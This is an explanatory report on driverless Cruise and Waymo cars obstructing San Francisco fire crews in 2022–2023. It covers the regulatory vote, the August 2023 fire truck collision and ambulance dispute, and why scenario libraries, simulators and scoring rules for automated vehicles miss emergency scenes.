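The delays are harder to assess. Some crews that met a robotaxi were heading to calls where they turned out not to be needed. The call on Palou Avenue ended while the Waymo was in the way. In April, a Cruise car near Geary Boulevard blocked an engine and obstructed the water supply for what proved to be a false alarm. These incidents caused no known harm, but the cars would have obstructed crews just as much at a serious fire.

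On 14 July, a Cruise car blocked both places where Truck 5 could have set up its ladder at a serious fire in a fully occupied apartment building at Post and Larkin streets. The crew waited 30 seconds, but the car didn't move. Mission Local did not report any resulting injuries.

### Nicholson's case and the companies' replies

Nicholson said she was not against the technology but wanted the companies to fix these problems before expanding. She told the commission that it was "not our job to babysit their vehicles". The department handled 160,000 calls a year, she said, and its crews could not look after a car on the way to a call or raise ladders while dealing with a robotaxi.

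Waymo and Cruise offered training to firefighters and police. Waymo said it had trained 2,500 first responders, including more than 900 from San Francisco's police and fire departments. Cruise had made a 19-minute video with local responders that included repeated instructions to call a company phone number. City officials replied that the training did not address the current problems. They wanted cars that recognised caution tape, cones and wires, and remote staff who responded faster. When the city reviewed sample incidents with the companies, both cited errors by their remote advisers.

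Cruise said it stayed in contact with first responders and used their feedback to improve its cars. At the August meeting, its vice president Prashanthi Rao Raman said the cars had driven more than 3 million miles safely, the vast majority of them unnoticed. Later that month, Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* reported more than 168,000 interactions with emergency vehicles in the first seven months of 2023, or about 800 a day. At that rate, many were probably just vehicles passing with their sirens on. The figure supports Cruise's claim that trouble was unusual, but driving past an ambulance is much easier than finding a way out of a closed street. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* (2023) estimated fewer than one reported incident per 60,000 miles, though it had no comparable figure for human drivers.

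Waymo said it had shared more detail about its safety methods and performance than any other AV company. It also said its first million driverless miles had included no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, according to *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data* (2023), a news report carried by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin.

San Francisco disputed how good that record was. Tumlin and colleagues found two injury collisions in about 1.9 million miles of Waymo driving in the city from June to November 2022, and calculated a rate of 104 injuries per 100 million miles, 1.3 times the national average of 80. The state commission objected that the sample was too small and that the national average included very different roads. It also noted that another vehicle had rear-ended the Waymo in one collision, and that Waymo reported no contact with its car in the other.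 The objection about sample size is sound, because with only two events a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 13 to 376 per 100 million miles, too wide to show whether Waymo was safer or more dangerous than average.

Even a perfect collision record would not have addressed Nicholson's concerns, because a robotaxi can sit outside a fire station for eight minutes without hitting anything. The city praised Cruise's cars for appearing to obey speed limits, but argued that crash rates did not measure the new hazards the cars created.

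In October 2023 Cruise announced software changes, including better detection of fire hoses and caution tape and a way for its vehicles to leave emergency scenes. Transport Topics observed that many of the changes appeared to address problems San Francisco had raised.

### The August hearing and vote

The California Public Utilities Commission regulates paid passenger services, while the California DMV decides whether an AV may drive on public roads. Cruise could already charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Waymo could charge for rides throughout the city, but only with a safety driver aboard. Both wanted to sell driverless rides across the city at all hours, with no limit on the number of cars. The commission had planned to vote on their requests in June, but city officials won a delay, as the Los Angeles Times (2023) reported.

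On 7 August, three days before the vote, the commission held a meeting about interference with first responders. It asked the companies and the city how often cars had stopped unexpectedly, how people had cleared them and how quickly blocked responders needed the road back. The fire department said they needed it back immediately. Nicholson said five of the reported incidents had happened in the past week. Kerr reported that both companies acknowledged the incidents but had not directly explained why their technology behaved this way.

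San Francisco wanted the commission to limit the hours, area and fleet size of paid robotaxis rather than ban them, and to allow each expansion only after public evidence that the cars were interfering less. It also wanted the commission to collect data on emergency interference as a condition of the permits. Tumlin and colleagues said that approving the expansion before setting reporting rules and performance standards was backwards. Connecticut Public (2023) reported that several police and firefighter unions and associations wrote to the commission urging it to wait.

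Waymo replied that its application met the existing requirements and that the city was trying to reopen policy decisions the commission had already made. Waymo's supporters, including business groups, disability organisations and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, expected robotaxis to improve road safety and help people who found it hard to get around.

The California Public Utilities Commission approved the expansion by 3 votes to 1 on 10 August, California Globe reported. Its *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which covers Waymo, gives three main reasons. Waymo had submitted a complete application with a reasonable plan for passenger safety. The commission's 2020 rules did not make a permit depend on past performance. The DMV had authority over the cars' driving safety and had already approved them to operate throughout the city at all hours.

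The commission agreed that unplanned stops and improper interactions with first responders were hazards. But it described the incidents the city reported as "anecdotes" and found them too weak to justify changing its decision. It promised to develop better reporting rules in a separate proceeding and noted that it could still suspend or revoke a permit.

The commission was right that the reports could not show how common interference was, because they came from one side and covered only what someone had time to write down. However, they were strong evidence of particular faults. The two Cruise cars on Clay Street had driven through two lines of tape, which was a problem regardless of how many miles the company's cars had driven. The commission was also asking the city for systematic data that the companies were much better placed to supply. It could have required the companies to report every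 interference with a first responder without first determining how common such incidents were.

By 16 August 2023, the City and County of San Francisco had counted more than 43 written fire department reports about Cruise alone. There were more reports in the first half of August than in all of July, the previous peak. On 17 August, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire truck. In September, Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Kevin Mullin asked NHTSA to start collecting data on interference with emergency responders.

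## The Cruise collision with a fire truck, August 2023

At 10:23 p.m. on 17 August 2023, a week after the state commission's vote, a fire truck hit a Cruise robotaxi at Polk and Turk streets in San Francisco. Police said the truck was heading to an emergency with its red lights and siren on, according to KTVU's *Cruise will comply with DMV request to cut fleet in half*. Several videos described in ABC7 News' *Driverless Cruise car struck by SF firetruck, injuring passenger, company says* (2023) show that the truck, travelling south, had moved into the northbound lane, as fire trucks do to get round other cars. Cruise said its car had entered the intersection on a green light.

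The truck hit the side of the robotaxi and set off the airbags. The only passenger, a woman in the back seat, bumped her head, according to CBS News' *Driverless robotaxi crashes with fire truck in San Francisco; Passenger injured*. An ambulance took her to hospital with injuries that Cruise believed were not severe.

### Cruise's account and the firefighters'

In a preliminary analysis published the next day, Cruise said the car identified the siren as soon as it was distinguishable from the background noise, and the truck almost as soon as it came into view. But buildings at that intersection hide cross traffic until it is very close. The truck was also in the oncoming lane, which made its path harder to predict. The car detected the risk of a collision and braked, but could not avoid the crash.

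The videos confirm which lane the truck was in, and the police confirm that its lights and siren were on. Anyone can check the sight lines at the corner. The rest of the account, including the green light and everything about detection, prediction and braking, comes only from Cruise. The company gave no speeds, distances or times, so its analysis does not show how long before impact the car detected the siren.

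A firefighter at the scene said the car did not yield. ABC7 News reported that one of the firefighters involved told police, "It looked like it lurched." A car can lurch by braking hard or by speeding up, so the remark is consistent both with Cruise's account and with one less favorable to the company.

In a filing to the state commission on 11 September, the city's transport and planning agencies wrote that the car had failed to yield as the Vehicle Code requires (San Francisco, 2023). ABC7 News pointed out that the fire department is also responsible for making sure an intersection is clear before its trucks cross. The robotaxi and the truck's driver could therefore both have been partly at fault.

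### Detecting a responding vehicle

An AV can detect a responding vehicle by its siren, its lights, or its shape and movement. Waymo (2017) described a system of microphones that estimates where a siren is coming from. The car may then pull over if the siren is behind it, or yield at the intersection if the siren is ahead.

A car can work out the direction of a siren by comparing when the sound reaches microphones in different places. Sound takes about 3 milliseconds to travel a metre, so if two microphones are a metre apart, a siren directly to the left reaches the left one 3 milliseconds sooner, while a siren directly ahead reaches both at once. The method works well on an open road.

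At a city corner, a building may block the direct path between the siren and the car. The sound then bends around the corner and bounces off the buildings opposite, so several copies reach the microphones at slightly different times. The loudest copy may come from a wall on the wrong side of the street. Engine noise and wind make the siren harder to pick out, and a detector sensitive enough to catch every faint siren will also react to trucks several streets away. Software can therefore detect a nearby siren before it can tell which street the truck is on.

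Automated vehicles use cameras to detect flashing emergency lights. *Responding to Emergency Vehicles*, by the self-driving developer Aurora, describes training the company's software on labelled camera images so that it associates rapid changes in the brightness and colour of a vehicle's lights with an emergency. Lidar and radar add the vehicle's position and speed, but none of these sensors can detect a vehicle through a building. At night a camera might pick up red light flickering on the walls across the intersection, but the software would have to recognise the flicker as a sign of a truck not yet in view.

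### Predicting a truck in the wrong lane

Prediction models learn mostly from recorded traffic, in which almost every vehicle keeps to its lane and stops at red lights. Many also use the lane lines on a stored map to generate a vehicle's likely paths. For a southbound vehicle in a southbound lane facing a red light, such a model would assign most of the probability to stopping.

A southbound truck in the northbound lane fits none of the usual paths. It might be overtaking and about to return to the southbound lane, turning left, or going straight through. If the model divides its estimate among these possibilities, the planner may not calculate a high enough risk to brake hard until the truck is closer. The truck's position in the oncoming lane could therefore have delayed the car's braking, but Cruise did not publish its model's predictions, so this explanation cannot show how long any delay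 was.

The truck's lane probably also made it harder to see. InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Collides With San Francisco Fire Truck, One Injured* reported that the truck hit the right side of the car. A southbound truck can hit a car's right side squarely only if the car is facing west. The truck was in the northbound half of Polk Street, which a westbound car crosses first. The corner building hides a vehicle in that half for longer than one in the far half, and the car reaches its path sooner. This supports Cruise's claim that the truck came into view late.

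### Stopping distance at a blind corner

The danger of seeing the fire truck late depends heavily on the car's speed. Cruise released no measurements, so this example assumes that the car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. Its stopping distance is then its speed multiplied by 0.3 seconds, plus its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate.

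| Speed | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 3.4 m | 10.4 m | about 14 m |
| 17.5 mph | 2.3 m | 5.1 m | about 7.5 m |
| 15 mph | 2.0 m | 3.7 m | about 6 m |

Suppose the truck comes into view when the car is 8 metres from the truck's path. If the car is travelling at 25 mph and brakes as hard as it can, it still reaches that path at about 19 mph. With the same sensors and brakes, it would stop about half a metre short from 17.5 mph and more than 2 metres short from 15 mph.

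At 25 mph, the illustration matches Cruise's account that the car detected the truck promptly and braked but still crashed. It also supports the company's remark that the corner is difficult "for humans and AVs alike". A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 27 metres to stop from that speed, so a person relying on sight alone would have done worse than the car.

But a siren can warn a driver before the truck is visible. Slowing from 25 to 15 mph at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes about 2.5 seconds and 23 metres, including the 0.3-second reaction. A fire truck doing 30 mph covers about 34 metres in that time, so the car would need to detect the siren when the truck was still about 34 metres from the point where it came into view. That seems a modest requirement, since sirens are meant to clear traffic. The car would not need to know the siren's direction either,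 because slowing down before a blind intersection makes sense whichever street the truck is on.

Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Guidehouse Insights, told KTVU that although the car would normally have had the right of way, it should probably have detected the approaching truck and at least slowed before entering the intersection.

Cruise's defence is therefore incomplete, because the hidden corner explains why the car detected the truck late but not why it was going too fast to stop. The software should have slowed the car more if the siren was distinguishable several seconds earlier. If it became distinguishable only at the last moment, the detector may have been too weak for a city street, or noise and buildings may have masked the siren for everyone. Cruise could have narrowed down the explanations by publishing when the car identified the siren and how fast it was going.

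Another Cruise car crashed the same evening at 26th and Mission streets, where, by the company's account, a driver ran a red light at high speed. The Cruise car also had a green light, and it also detected the other vehicle but braked too late. An ordinary car has no siren to warn cross traffic while it is hidden behind a building, so the same defence is stronger for this crash than for the fire truck collision.

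The day after the collision, an ABC7 News crew filmed another fire truck at the same intersection. Cars had already pulled over, and the truck drove on the wrong side of the road to get past them. A Cruise car did not stop until the truck had passed it. This is only one observation, and the other drivers may have had a clearer view, but the Cruise car could presumably detect the truck and was slow to respond.

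### What Cruise changed

Cruise's *Improving emergency vehicle and first responder interactions*, published on 12 October 2023, described a change that addresses the problem at the blind corner. After the change, the company's cars slowed to 70 percent of the speed limit at an early sign of a nearby siren, even when no emergency vehicle was visible. On a 25 mph street, that is 17.5 mph, which is just slow enough to avoid the crash in the illustration.

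Cruise also said it had improved its predictions of whether, and how fast, a fire truck would continue through a red light. The software could now choose extra places to stop before an intersection when it detected lights or a siren, and the company was working on detecting more kinds of siren sooner.

Cruise did not say that the crash had prompted the updates. A spokesperson told NBC Bay Area only that they had taken effect within the past few months, so it is unclear whether the car at Polk and Turk already had some of them. The company's wording also implies that its cars had slowed for sirens before the updates, but not as early. Still, Cruise could evidently make its existing cars slow for a siren even when they could not see the emergency vehicle.

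### The ambulance on 14 August

Three days before the collision, two Cruise cars were at the scene of another emergency, at Seventh and Harrison streets, where a pedestrian had suffered life-threatening injuries. In a report that became public about two weeks later, the ambulance crew wrote that they had loaded the patient but could not leave at first because the Cruise cars were not moving. "This delay, no matter how minimal, contributed to a poor [patient] outcome," they added, as quoted in SFist's *SF Fire Department Now Says Two Cruise Cars Blocked First Responders* (2023). The patient died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching hospital.

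The crew reported that the two cars were in the right-hand lanes of a four-lane, one-way street, according to The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023). A police vehicle in another lane had to move before the ambulance could leave.

Cruise denied causing any delay. KTVU's *San Francisco Fire Department says Cruise cars hindered life-saving efforts* includes a statement in which the company said the first car left promptly when the light turned green and the second stopped to yield to responders who were directing traffic. Cruise said other vehicles, including another ambulance, passed the second car on its right, and the ambulance carrying the patient could have done the same. It also said that ambulance left as soon as the patient was aboard.

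Cruise showed its footage to The New York Times. One of its cars appeared to leave before the crew loaded the patient, which conflicts with the crew's account that two cars were in the way. The ambulance passed the other car about 90 seconds after the crew finished loading. A police officer had spoken to one of Cruise's remote assistance staff through that car, but the company moved it only after the ambulance left.

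The footage is good evidence that there was room to pass the second car, though Cruise chose what to release. It does not explain the 90 seconds, which the crew may have spent treating the patient, waiting for the police vehicle to move, or looking for a way around the robotaxi. Another ambulance passed on the right, but this one may not have had as easy a way out from where it was parked. At most, the remaining Cruise car contributed to a delay of about 90 seconds, and it may not have contributed at all.

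Neither side published medical evidence on whether so short a delay affected the patient's chances. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson replied to Cruise that "seconds matter". But in mid-September her department and the city's transport agency said jointly that a city bus had struck the man after he fell while crossing behind it. He had severe head injuries as well as heavy bleeding, according to SFist's *Pedestrian Who Died in August Incident the SFFD Blamed on Cruise Vehicles* (2023). According to Gizmodo's *A Robotaxi Was Blamed for a San Francisco Man's Death*, the agencies also said that Nicholson had not attributed the death to Cruise, and that press reports had relied on an internal report by a staff member at the scene.

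In the part of the statement that Gizmodo quotes, the chief declined to blame the cars for the death, which leaves open whether they delayed the ambulance. Gizmodo interpreted this more broadly, as a finding by the city that Cruise was not at fault for the death.

### Half the fleet

On 18 August, the day after the fire truck collision, the California DMV asked Cruise to halve its driverless fleet while the agency investigated "concerning incidents" in San Francisco. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. The DMV said the limit would last until it finished investigating and Cruise took corrective action, according to the Associated Press article *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. The DMV could also suspend or revoke Cruise's permits if it found an unreasonable risk to public safety.

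On 16 August, the day before the crash, the city had asked the state commission to pause the expansion. In its motion, quoted in Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half*, the city warned of "serious harm" if Cruise could expand without limits. The DMV's request temporarily gave the city part of what it wanted.

The cap should have reduced encounters with fire trucks by putting fewer cars on the road, but it did not change how each car behaved. Allowing three times as many cars at night as during the day was reasonable if the aim was to keep robotaxis out of daytime traffic, but the Polk and Turk crash happened at night.

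Transport Topics reported that Cruise was still complying with the limit in mid-October. Neither the police nor the DMV appears to have published a finding on who was at fault for the collision at Polk and Turk.

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits over a different crash. A human-driven car had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

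## Why responders' scene layouts escape scenario libraries

Fire crews routinely use hoses and caution tape, so Cruise could have tested for both long before its October 2023 update improved its cars' detection of them. AV companies do not publish their scenario libraries, so outsiders cannot check whether Cruise's included hoses. But engineers have described how they build these libraries, and researchers have released large collections of unusual driving situations. These sources suggest several stages at which an emergency scene can be left out of a library.

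### From a sentence to a simulation

A developer could in principle drive a car until it had met every kind of danger. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, considered this too expensive for highly automated cars and proposed choosing and varying the situations deliberately. They described each situation at three levels of detail:

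- A functional scenario is a description in words. In their example, a car follows a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, on a curve.
- A logical scenario replaces the words with variables and gives each a range. The car's speed might run from 60 to 130 km/h.
- A concrete scenario fixes one value for every variable, so that a simulator can run it and repeat it exactly.

*The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) contains concrete scenarios extracted from recordings of highway traffic, for use with the United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping. Engineers who analyse a recording assign each situation to an existing template or write a new one, according to *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021). If the closest template for an emergency scene is "stationary vehicle ahead", they may record a fire engine parked across the lane but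 leave out its hose and crew.

The vocabulary used to describe scenes also limits what goes into the library. Menzel and colleagues start from a fixed vocabulary of objects and relations, which they suggest drawing from sources such as traffic regulations and road-building standards. A vocabulary based on California's traffic code could include fire hoses, which the code mentions, but one based on a motorway construction manual probably would not.

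Engineers can lose some situations when they turn a written description of a vehicle's operating conditions into variables. A company might describe its operational design domain as "city streets in dry weather", which includes streets where a building is on fire. The variables might cover lane widths, speed limits and rainfall, but include nothing that could represent a fire. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, calls this kind of mismatch a major source of gaps in a system's specification.

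### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard, numbers the known hazardous situations Area 2 and the unknown hazardous ones Area 3. The examples here are illustrations:

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
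|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | Area 2: a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus | Area 3: a fallen trolleybus wire catches on the roof |
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: the car follows light traffic on a dry road | Area 4: a harmless oddity, such as a sofa on the pavement |

The standard aims to have developers show that a car behaves safely in known situations and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones, according to *Automotive Industry Insights* from ASAM, a standards body for the car industry. It also requires monitoring after release, partly to check the developer's original estimate of the remaining risk, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

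Whether a fire scene counts as known depends on how specifically the developer describes it. A charged hose across the lane has been a known hazard since at least June 2022, when a driverless car drove over hoses on Anza Street, but the exact combination of wire, tape and hill on Clay Street in March 2023 may have been new to everyone. Almost every fire will be unknown if the developer records only exact arrangements, whereas if it records "emergency scene" as a single entry, one successful test might appear to cover them all.

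ISO (2022) also distinguishes two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the designers asked for, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range. A car might cross a hose because nobody wrote a rule against it, which is an insufficiency of specification, or because it has the rule but cannot see the hose in time, which is a performance insufficiency.

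A scenario library is better at exposing missed detections than missing rules, because engineers derive its tests from the same specification that guides the car's design. If the specification omits fire hoses, the tests probably will too, and the car can pass all of them without having a rule for hoses. Menzel and colleagues doubted that anyone could write a complete set of requirements for highly automated cars, so there is good reason to look for missing rules outside the specification, including in firefighters' reports.

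### One fire written as a template

A functional scenario for a city fire might read: "An AV approaches a block where a crew is fighting a building fire and occupies part of the road." The logical scenario could then give eight features four possible values each:

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| First fire engine | along the kerb; at 45 degrees across one lane; at 45 degrees across both lanes; square across the street |
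| Hose | none; flat along the kerb; charged along the kerb; charged across the lane |
| Cones | none; a taper closing one lane; a row closing the street; a row with a gap |
| Caution tape | none; at the near end; at the far end; at both ends |
| Firefighter nearest the AV | out of sight; working the pump; dragging hose; walking towards the AV |
| Police officer | absent; signalling stop; waving cars into a side street; waving cars through |
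| Traffic signal | green; red; flashing; dark |
| Visibility | clear day; clear night; smoke by day; smoke at night |

The template also needs ranges for speeds and distances. The AV might start at 10 to 30 mph, between 40 and 150 metres from the engine. In one concrete scenario, it approaches at 25 mph on a clear night with a green signal. The engine is 60 metres ahead, angled at 45 degrees across one lane, and a charged hose crosses the road 10 metres before the engine. There are no cones or tape. A firefighter is dragging hose, and an officer is waving cars into a side street.

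A simulator could run this scenario, with the officer's gesture beginning when the AV reaches a chosen distance. The format works well for things with a position and a speed. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) traces the format's origin to the need to specify traffic in simulation.

A scenario file is much less suited to describing what the objects mean. It can give the position of every cone without recording whether the row guides cars past or keeps them out. It can show two people waving their arms without recording that one is an officer whose signals override the traffic light and the other is a bystander. The test writer has to put this information into the expected behaviour, separately from the layout.

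The template also fixes which people and objects appear, and what they can do, before the run begins. None of its eight rows covers the sandwich boards that closed Clay Street or the chock that an officer placed against a robotaxi's tyre on Sacramento Street. An author can add these once someone has reported them. Scripting the sequence of actions is harder, because a real crew decides what to do next after seeing what the car did. If responders had four possible actions at each of five moments, a single layout would have 1,024 possible sequences.

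### 65,536 layouts

Eight features with four values each give 4⁸, or 65,536, layouts, without counting differences in position. If three of the objects can each be in any of ten places, the total is 1,000 times larger, about 65.5 million. Some combinations make no sense and can be dropped, but the number remains large.

The amount of computing is manageable. If each run takes a minute, a thousand simulators working in parallel would finish the 65,536 layouts in just over an hour and the 65.5 million in about 45 days. Developers can also test a sample, with one method choosing layouts so that every pair of values appears together at least once. That would take only a few dozen runs for this template. It would catch a car that ignores an officer whenever the signal is green, but it could miss one that crosses a hose only in smoke, at night, while an officer is waving. Menzel and colleagues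 noted that such methods generate tests systematically but do not establish how much coverage is enough.

Deciding what the car should do may take longer than running the simulations. Every test case needs an expected behaviour and a set of acceptable variations. If a fire officer spent five minutes on each of the 65,536 layouts, it would take about 5,500 hours, or more than two and a half working years. General rules, such as never crossing an unprotected hose and always obeying an officer, would settle many layouts quickly. A developer would still need experts for cases where the rules conflict, such as when an officer waves a car over an unprotected hose.

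### Rare layouts in a common kind of scene

Recorded driving can supply layouts that nobody thought to write down, but only if a car with sensors passes them. If a layout turns up at random, once every *m* miles on average, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* miles is 1 − e^(−*n*/*m*). For a layout met once per million miles on average, a 95 percent chance of at least one sighting takes about 3 million miles. Each sighting covers only one angle of approach and one lighting condition, and a 95 percent chance of at least ten sightings takes almost 16 million miles.

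In a letter to AV developers in July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". Such scenes can be common even if each layout is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet met some emergency scene every 1,000 miles and that all 65,536 layouts were equally likely. The fleet would then meet each layout about once every 65.5 million miles, and would have to drive 196 million miles to have a 95 percent chance of meeting a particular one.

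Some real layouts are much more common than others, and a fleet would encounter those early. Human drivers can also recognise a fire and turn off without having seen the same arrangement before. A library can reasonably omit a rare layout, but that rarity is a poor excuse for software that handles emergency scenes badly in general.

A developer can also miss emergency scenes that its fleet has recorded. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Waymo searched its driving logs for unusual situations. Most of the search criteria relied on labels that software had already attached to the recordings, including detected objects and their predicted movements. If that software does not recognise a hose, a search based on its labels will miss it. Waymo partly addressed this by also using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to search for particular rare objects, but someone first had to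 choose those objects.

### A charged hose in simulation

A simulator can test how a car responds to a fire hose only if someone has modelled the hose. An empty supply hose lies almost flat, while a charged one is a stiff tube that may be about 12 centimetres high. From 40 metres away, the charged hose spans less than 0.2 degrees vertically, so a lidar with widely spaced beams may hit it with only one beam or miss it. A simulated hose that is too thick or too brightly coloured would be easier to detect than a real one.

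The simulator also needs a consequence for driving over a hose. The car can cross a hose drawn on the road surface without penalty, but hitting one modeled as a solid object ends the run in a collision, even when the crew has laid a ramp that makes crossing legal. The simulator has to include the ramp and whether the hose is charged, or the car will learn the wrong behavior in some layouts.

Emergency lights are another difficulty. Feldman and colleagues also mounted flashing lights on a grey Ford Fiesta and filmed it with a phone at various distances. One detector's average confidence that it saw a car was highest at 10 metres. At shorter distances the lights saturated the image, and between 10 and 30 metres the glare increasingly hid the car. A simulator that draws the lights as small coloured patches, without glare, would miss both effects. The detector and camera were not those of a robotaxi,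 so the distances may be different for one, but simulators probably still need to include glare.

### Firefighters who never react

A common way to simulate other road users is to replay a recording of them, so they repeat the same movements whatever the simulated car does. This works for a few seconds if the simulated car stays close to the original car's path. But if the original driver stopped for a firefighter and the simulated car keeps going, the recorded firefighter will carry on as if the car had stopped, and may even walk through it.

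Developers can instead program simulated people to react or train a model of how they move. Such models mainly have to make pedestrians and drivers follow plausible paths and avoid each other, but the important reactions at a fire are different. A firefighter may shout, bang on the bonnet, drag a hose out of the way or abandon a task to deal with the car. An officer who gets no response may switch from a wave to a flare. Ordinary traffic recordings contain few examples of these reactions, and WOD-E2E provides camera images without sound.

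Responders' reactions to a car matter because they can make the scene harder for it to navigate. If the car stops in the wrong place, the crew may reroute a hose around it and block an exit that was open a minute earlier. A test with a fixed scene omits this consequence of the car's stop.

Responders' own catalogues do not yet fill the gap. Trefz and colleagues compiled step-by-step scenarios for police and fire crews in Texas, such as stopping an AV without a safety driver or reaching an unconscious passenger. Several include a note that a Level 4 vehicle should detect flashing lights and sirens and respond as the traffic code requires, an assumption that a library for testing AVs would have to check. The catalogue could still help developers program simulated responders, because it describes what a trained officer might do after a car fails to obey.

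### When stopping counts as a pass

A simulator needs a rule for scoring each run. Collisions are easy to count, but a car that stops in front of a fire engine and stays there doesn't cause one. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a survey of documented incidents, describes delays and extra work for responders that a test scoring only crashes would miss.

Some scoring methods do penalise excessive caution. For WOD-E2E, trained raters scored the car's possible paths out of 10. They deducted 2 points for an infraction involving safety, the law or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or poor progress. Improper behaviour around emergency vehicles counts as a legal infraction.

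If a car stops in an ambulance's way and a rater faults it on the law, braking and progress, the standard deductions leave a score of 6, which the dataset treats as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. Raters may deduct more when several faults coincide, so they could still fail this car. But each path lasts only five seconds, so raters can't tell a car that is about to move on from one that will block the street for half an hour.

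The next step compares a driving model with these ratings, but it allows too wide a margin to keep a car off a hose. A model receives a rated path's full score if it stays close enough to that path. When the rated path starts at less than 1.4 metres per second, about walking pace, the model may be up to 2 metres ahead of it after three seconds and 3.6 metres ahead after five. If the ideal path is to stay still 2 metres short of a hose, a model could roll onto the hose and still get the full score. Several cars in San Francisco stopped and then edged forward in this way.

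A better pass criterion would measure what responders need, such as how long a fire engine has to wait and how much road width is left clear for it. A test might require the car to leave at least 3 metres clear, enough for an engine, within ten seconds of an instruction to move. Fire departments would be better placed than developers to set the exact numbers.

### How improvised are emergency scenes?

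Emergency scenes are easier to catalogue than the word "improvised" suggests. US responders have national guidance on managing traffic at incidents, including the U.S. Fire Administration's *Traffic Incident Management Systems* (2012), and many departments have their own written procedures.

Responders position the blocking vehicle fairly consistently. Fire Engineering's *Firefighting Basics* puts a "blocker truck" about 100 feet from the incident, at the same 45-degree angle that Phoenix requires. Cone placement also follows rules. *Traffic Incident Management Area*, a reference card from the training site ResponderSafety.com, recommends a 320-foot taper with 8 cones on a 40 mph road and a 780-foot taper with 18 cones at 65 mph. The Baltimore County Fire Department's *Highway* (2020) typically calls for cones to be no further apart, in feet, than the speed limit in miles per hour.

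The order of events is also partly predictable. Caltrans advises responders who start with flares to add cones or similar devices as soon as practical, and crews that arrive later to park without disturbing the established traffic flow. A library could include the early and late versions of a scene and the steps between them.

But nearly all of this is advice. The only mandatory statements in the Caltrans chapter concern how to mount certain signs and when to remove or cover them. A sign announcing an emergency scene is optional. For incidents under 30 minutes, Caltrans says that closing a lane with cones or similar devices is generally not practical, and it makes the responders on scene responsible for traffic control. The shortest scenes may therefore give an AV the fewest standard cues.

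Crews also have to adapt their layouts to the equipment they have. *Roadway Incident Safety Teaching Topic Package 3*, from the same training site, gives a procedure for crews with five or more cones and says there are many other ways to set a taper. A crew with only five cones cannot lay the eight recommended at 40 mph, so it may space the cones further apart, shorten the taper or rely on the truck.

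Other decisions depend on the emergency itself. The hose's path depends on where the hydrant and the fire are. A crew may close one lane or the whole road, and Fire Engineering notes that police often dislike a full closure. An officer may let a resident through but turn everyone else away. A scenario library can contain many plausible examples of these choices, but no table of distances can predict them.

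Most of this guidance is also about highways, where the aim is usually to move traffic past the incident. A library built mainly from highway diagrams could therefore make a car more likely to look for a way through the cones at a building fire, where the crew may want nobody to pass.

Tests can cover many of the known failures using only the parts of a scene that vary little between incidents. NHTSA's letter lists flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones among the things that AVs had failed to recognise or respond to, and crews use the lights, flares and cones in broadly similar ways from one incident to the next. Hoses and tape were the problem in many of the San Francisco reports, and their appearance varies much less than the layout around them. Improvisation by crews does not explain why two cars drove through caution tape, but it is a better explanation for trouble with gestures,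 partial closures and scenes that change around a car.

### Emergency vehicles in long-tail datasets

Several datasets released in 2025 and 2026 concentrate on the "long tail", researchers' term for the many kinds of rare driving situation. Of these, WOD-E2E has the clearest emergency content. Xu and colleagues estimated how rare its situations are by searching 6.39 million miles of driving logs. Software flagged 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of what it flagged, leaving roughly 0.03 percent of all the driving.

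The dataset has 4,021 clips, sorted into eleven types. The "special vehicles" type includes emergency vehicles that block the road because of a crash or construction, and those the car has to pull over for. Other types include fires beside the road and people in uniform directing traffic at roadworks. Intersections, debris and pedestrians are the largest groups. A model could score well on average and still be poor at emergency scenes, because those few clips have little effect on the average.

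Training on the clips raised a simple driving model's score on a similar internal test set slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10. Adding views from more cameras raised it to 7.30. The scores cover all types of situations together, so they do not show whether training improved the model's performance at emergency scenes.

Other collections cover related situations but don't deal directly with responders' scene layouts. *nuReasoning* (2026) has 20,000 clips that experts confirmed as significant, many of them at roadworks, including some with people directing traffic by hand. Those clips could help with interpreting an officer's gestures, but a worker with a sign usually wants cars to pass through slowly, while an officer at a fire may be sending them away. *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Risk Semantic Distillaion from VLM* (2025) tests a driving model on Bench2Drive, which has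 44 kinds of difficult situation, including accidents and construction.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces 1,000 nine-second scenarios, including road closures and accidents, with 88 percent in daylight. Given the finding in its title, a model might correctly explain that a street is closed and still plan a path into it, so testers have to score the path as well as the explanation.

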